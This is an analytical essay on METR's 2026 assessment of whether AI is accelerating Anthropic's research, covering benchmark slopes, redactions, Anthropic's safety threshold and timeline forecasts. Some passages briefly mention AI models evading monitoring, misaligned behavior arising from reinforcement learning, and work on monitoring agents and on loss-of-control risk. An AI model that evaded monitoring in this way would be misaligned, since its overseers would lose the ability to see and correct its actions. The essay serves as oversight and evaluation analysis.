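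Kaplan also objects to using loss as a limit. A company could adjust its training to make the published figure look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behavior. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss alongside overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan thus treats this speedup as something to measure separately rather than infer from either curve.

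### Scales without equal steps

A slope ratio assumes that a point gained near 160 is as much progress as a point gained near 130. The benchmark results don't guarantee this. They show which models do better on which tests, but the distances between models also depend on the S-shaped curve that the index assumes. IQ scores have the same problem, since nobody knows whether the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 115 to 130.

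Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 130, 145 and 175. The gains are 15 and 30, for a slope ratio of 2. On a scale where every point above 145 counts for half as much, the scores would be 130, 145 and 160, and the ratio would be 1. This second scale would rank the models in the same order and, with a suitably adjusted curve, predict the same benchmark results. Loss has a similar problem, because a drop from 0.90 to 0.88 need not add as much ability as a drop from 0.70 to 0.68.

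Converting points into effective compute makes them easier to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues give a figure of 6.5 ECI points per factor of *e* in algorithmic efficiency. If this figure also holds for AECI and for compute, Anthropic's earlier slope of 15.5 points a year corresponds to an 11-fold yearly increase in effective compute (*e*^(15.5/6.5)), and the later slope of 28.8 to an 84-fold increase. The latter is close to the 81-fold growth in Anthropic's example of a doubled rate of progress.

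The conversion works only if multiplying compute by *e* adds 6.5 points everywhere on the scale, which means that ten times the compute adds about 15 points. Anthropic could check this by scoring models that it trained with the same method but different amounts of compute, first among weaker models and then among stronger ones. If ten times the compute added 15 points among the models of 2024 but 25 among those of 2026, the scale alone would produce a slope ratio of about 1.7, even if research had not sped up.

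## An outside assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's research was accelerating. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR saw far more than outsiders normally do, but Anthropic did not let it publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

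### What METR asked and what it saw

METR focused on whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and worked from August 12 to October 29. Its evidence included:

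- benchmark scores, including those of models that Anthropic had not released
- measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the compute used for each
- data on headcount and AI use, and surveys of employees
- Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and its forecasts for a future model
- about 15 interviews with staff

Brinsa writes that this was more access than METR had expected, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about the division.

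METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### How METR reached "about twice as fast"

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one line to the scores before October 2025 and a steeper one to the scores since then. dprkay reads the steeper line in METR's chart as rising about 29 points a year. METR puts the ratio of the new slope to the old one at 1.9, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year (29 / 1.9). At those rates, Anthropic's scores rose about as much in the latest year as in the two years before it, as METR also says.

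METR published several other figures, which answer different questions:

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | Recent growth in AECI divided by earlier growth, for Anthropic's models |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% confidence interval for that ratio |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The ratio under other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores |
| 1.4 | The ratio when the analysis includes other developers' models |
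| About 2 | METR's overall judgment, which also draws on evidence it could not publish |
| 1.3 to 3 | Values for the overall pace that would not have surprised METR |
| About 80% | METR's guess at how much of the current acceleration is due to AI |

The confidence interval covers only errors in the models' scores, not uncertainty about which models to include or how difficulty varies from task to task. Solving a few more of the hardest tasks is a large improvement if those tasks are much harder than the rest, but a small one if they are only slightly harder. Changing this assumption about difficulty gives ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Since 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, the published scores are not enough to establish a doubling without the other evidence.

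METR offers two explanations for the lower ratio of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress at the time, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores are a poor guide to how fast capabilities used to grow. METR also says Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

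Including the unreleased models helps answer the previous section's objection that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump with no lasting change in pace. If the old rate had resumed after the jump, later models would fall on a line parallel to the earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit that pattern but the internal ones do not. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published in a system card for one of its Haiku models, to 1.9. METR dated unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them, to place them on the same timeline as the released ones.

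A jump may still account for part of the change, as it does in dprkay's refit of the scores. dprkay finds it hard to see Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 as anything but a jump. If better algorithms alone had produced that lead, dprkay argues, Anthropic should have been able to use them in Opus 4.7 too, unless it trained that model with unusually little compute.

These ratios are all for "well-specified" tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. METR says it may be overstating the acceleration if progress on messier work has been slower. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the newest scores depend on the few tests that are still hard.

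Most of the team concluded that the true pace in October 2026 was about twice the old one. Their range of 1.3 to 3 reflects their uncertainty and was not calculated with a formula. METR considers a tripled pace possible but has not measured one.

### Whether Anthropic had reached its threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion document published the same day, covers the models Anthropic had by July 15. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thinks it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for a doubled pace of progress.

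Anthropic said publicly in August that its research was not yet going twice as fast, though Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had lowered its confidence in that assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating. METR could compare the public report with a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, although a pace above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

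Both descriptions are accurate for 1.97, but only one makes clear that the company is at its threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". When it reviewed the February report, METR had likewise agreed that the risk was low but found the published evidence inadequate.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, goes further than the companion document and argues that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The case is fairly strong on one of the policy's two conditions, since the policy requires only a plausible link between the acceleration and AI, and METR thinks AI is the main cause. The case is weaker on the other condition, pace, because the policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If March 2024 to October 2025 was an unusually slow period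 for Anthropic, a doubling from that baseline might not be enough. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects and has not yet observed, and the company has told investors that it may imminently meet the threshold.

### How METR estimated AI's share

Readers can follow METR's reasoning about causes only in outline:

1. METR examined the data on training compute and confidently ruled out faster growth in it as the cause.
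2. It considered other causes besides help from AI, and judged that they probably played a large part when progress sped up in late 2025.
3. It gathered evidence of how much AI was helping by October 2026, including interviews and staff estimates.
4. It weighed the remaining explanations and guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%.

METR describes the last judgment as substantially uncertain. The 80% did not come from an experiment or regression, and Cotra says Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

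Some of the interview evidence is public. One researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because a single idea could take one or two days to set up, and that with AI's help they now test many more. Researchers also told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though they saw "signs of life". The acceleration therefore comes mostly from AI helping people do research.

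Staff also estimated their own speed-up in informal Slack polls by reacting with emojis. On average, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work in October. METR treats this as very loose evidence. Colleagues may be able to see one another's reactions, and the estimates can include Cadillac tasks.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, dprkay counts two who cited hiring, one as the top cause and the other as one of the top two. The researcher METR calls L preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it was a "non-AI factor".

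Hiring could plausibly account for the part of the acceleration that METR does not credit to AI. Suppose Anthropic had twice as many researchers as it would have had at its earlier growth rate. With λ at 0.5, its effective labor would be 1.41 times as large. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then go 1.41^0.55 = 1.21 times as fast, and overall progress would be 1.14 times as fast. Hiring at the usual rate would not count, because the earlier trend already includes it.

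### What "80% due to AI" means in numbers

A doubled pace with 80% due to AI does not mean that AI doubled the pace. If the effects of different causes multiply, AI's part is 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or 1.15. Taking 80% of the additional progress instead gives 1.8. The AI-driven part also depends on how large the total acceleration is:

| Total acceleration | Part due to AI, if its share is 80% | Part due to AI, if its share is 50% |
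|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.73 |

METR's figure of 80% applies only to October 2026. This is puzzling because METR's line for the year is straight. Suppose the pace was double throughout. In late 2025, other causes might have contributed a factor of 1.6 and AI a factor of 1.25. By October 2026, the factors would have to be 1.15 for other causes and 1.74 for AI. Each pair multiplies to 2, but only because the other causes faded about as quickly as AI's contribution grew.

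The effect of a backlog of good ideas could fade in that way, but the effect of a lasting improvement in training methods would not. OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 held roughly steady. If nostalgebraist is right that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both that change and Anthropic's in late 2025, it may still be producing most of the doubling. In that case, METR's 80% would be far too high.

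dprkay suspects that the total pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. If so, the other causes need not have faded as much, and AI could account for most of the later increase. There are too few models to tell whether the trend is a straight line or gradually steepens.

Tadepalli raises a different objection, that AI's share falls below 50% if Anthropic expanded its compute for experiments as AI made its researchers faster. Greenblatt's formula gives a sense of why. If labor and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain in research on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%.

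*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) instead assumes that only the growth in labor has accelerated. Anthropic could settle this with its records of experiment compute. If compute for experiments did grow faster, how much of the acceleration to credit to AI would depend on the purpose of the estimate. AI's help may have been the reason for buying the chips, but a rule limiting chips for experiments would still slow the research. For this reason, Tadepalli thinks the result favors such rules.

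### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the report that was not already public. METR could say that it had done so and whether findings depended on the missing material, and it added a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Together with Cotra's and dprkay's observations, the published descriptions give this picture:

| Conclusion | What readers can see | What Anthropic withheld |
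|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | AECI scores and the results of different analyses | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI causes most of the current acceleration | Quotations from researchers, the staff poll and METR's guess of 80% | METR's main reasons, and at least one competing explanation |
| Nothing obvious will stop further acceleration | METR's statement that it found no such bottleneck | Details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts |

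An outsider can therefore test the first conclusion to some extent, as dprkay did by refitting the chart. The other two depend much more on METR's judgment. Anyone who thinks hiring or reinforcement learning explains the acceleration cannot find out whether METR had good evidence against that view. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, since METR found the redacted evidence more informative than the rest. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain about it. Full publication might have allowed better criticism of the 80% figure without settling whether it was right.

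Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, made the same argument on X and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine.

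The concern about competitors is credible. A rival could use estimates of algorithmic progress to learn which methods are worth copying, and if the information sped up other companies, publishing it would add to the problem METR was investigating. But a company could give the same reason for withholding evidence that is merely embarrassing, and readers could not tell the difference. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning. It also disclosed that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

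### How forecasters used the estimate

Cotra uses the doubled pace to estimate the uplift for researchers. Because larger training runs provide part of the progress, better algorithms have to arrive more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace for several months takes still more labor, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times.

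That is close to the 12 from the staff polls, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra's figure is very uncertain and describes serial labor acceleration, whereas the poll asked people how much faster they worked. The calculation is also sensitive to AI's share. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling overall progress requires a labor acceleration of 5.3, but making it 1.7 times as fast requires only about 3.7, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

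In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project derive the figure of 1.7 from METR's two estimates, and it matches the 1.74 calculated above. They say this puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid AI progress. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a less than 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026.

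Their central forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher", AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They used METR's estimate in two main ways:

- They extended the recent rate of improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line, without assuming any further speed-up from automation. This gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty about the model's settings.
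- They took the many simulated futures from their existing model and kept only those in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In the median remaining future, the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027. Requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 as well moved the date later.

Other methods gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. One extrapolated the results of Anthropic's automation index, and another used staff reports of their own uplift. After considering all the methods, every author expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They name METR's report as the biggest reason for the change.

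Filtering the simulations makes the forecast depend heavily on the 1.7 figure. If the true figure is 1.3, the method discards the simulations closest to reality and keeps ones that were too fast. The model's structure may also be wrong, since it gave such a low probability to what seems to have happened, and filtering cannot fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but could not reach a firm conclusion. The other methods provide some protection, though several also start from Anthropic's data.

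METR's result surprised some forecasters more than others. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while Anthropic had estimated 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report.

Davidson considers the report strong evidence that AI will soon completely automate AI research, because AI is already better at it than Davidson had realized. Davidson considers it only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. Additional labor, Davidson argues, has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without a compute shortage, which contradicts the strictest views about bottlenecks. But a shortage could still slow research later, and some new algorithms may work only in larger models than companies can currently train.

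The formulas from the earlier section on compute support that caution. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labor and compute, an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 is still possible but requires a labor acceleration of about 15, compared with 3.7 at an elasticity of 1. If Anthropic's researchers have become 12 to 15 times as effective, the company may already be near the most that faster labor can achieve with its current chips. If they have become about four times as effective, there is much more room for further acceleration. METR's result fits both cases, so a better estimate of labor acceleration would help forecasters more than another estimate of the total pace.

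### Checking the next estimate

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed in a September 2026 essay that leading AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and named METR as a suitable choice. Chan and Huamani report that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, also supported giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. METR's assessment came close to this arrangement in the data it covered, but METR did not try the unreleased models, as an employee could have.

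Working inside a company would also let evaluators follow the research as it happens. METR had to reconstruct a year of research from records and recollections. With continuous access, it could ask researchers before they ran an experiment how long it would take without AI, or record who proposed an important idea while people still remembered. Its estimate of AI's share would then rely less on hindsight.

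In a progress report, METR (2025) had already described plans for similar work. It would periodically assess the risk that each company as a whole loses control of its AI, then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. Bot Mutiny mentions that METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing how well it monitors its agents. Comparable assessments of research speed at several companies would show whether Anthropic's acceleration is unusual. They would also help distinguish speedups from a new training method that spread through the industry from speedups due to AI's help within one company.

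Voluntary access leaves the company in control of what the public learns. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers demand the full report. Regular mandatory reporting would go further, because a company could not wait for a favorable moment to invite evaluators. It would also need common definitions. Pretraining loss, the shared measure that OpenAI proposes, has no common definition yet, since each company measures it on its own code.

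Companies have reasons both to overstate the number and to understate it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings, and investors may pay more for a company whose research is accelerating. A high figure also supports Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down. A low figure keeps the company below the threshold in its own safety policy, attracts less attention from regulators and reveals less to competitors. Because these incentives conflict, outsiders cannot correct a company's claim by assuming that it always exaggerates or always understates.

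Some checks would not require publishing trade secrets. A second team could see the same unredacted evidence and write down its estimate of AI's share before reading METR's. If one team said 80% and the other 40%, readers would learn how much the estimate depends on judgment. Anthropic could also release the redacted measures after a year or two, when rivals would gain less from them. And METR could publish a forecast of the next models' AECI scores under each explanation, which anyone could later compare with the results. The slope should stay near 29 points a year if a one-time change in training methods caused the acceleration, but keep rising if AI is the main cause and helps more with each generation.
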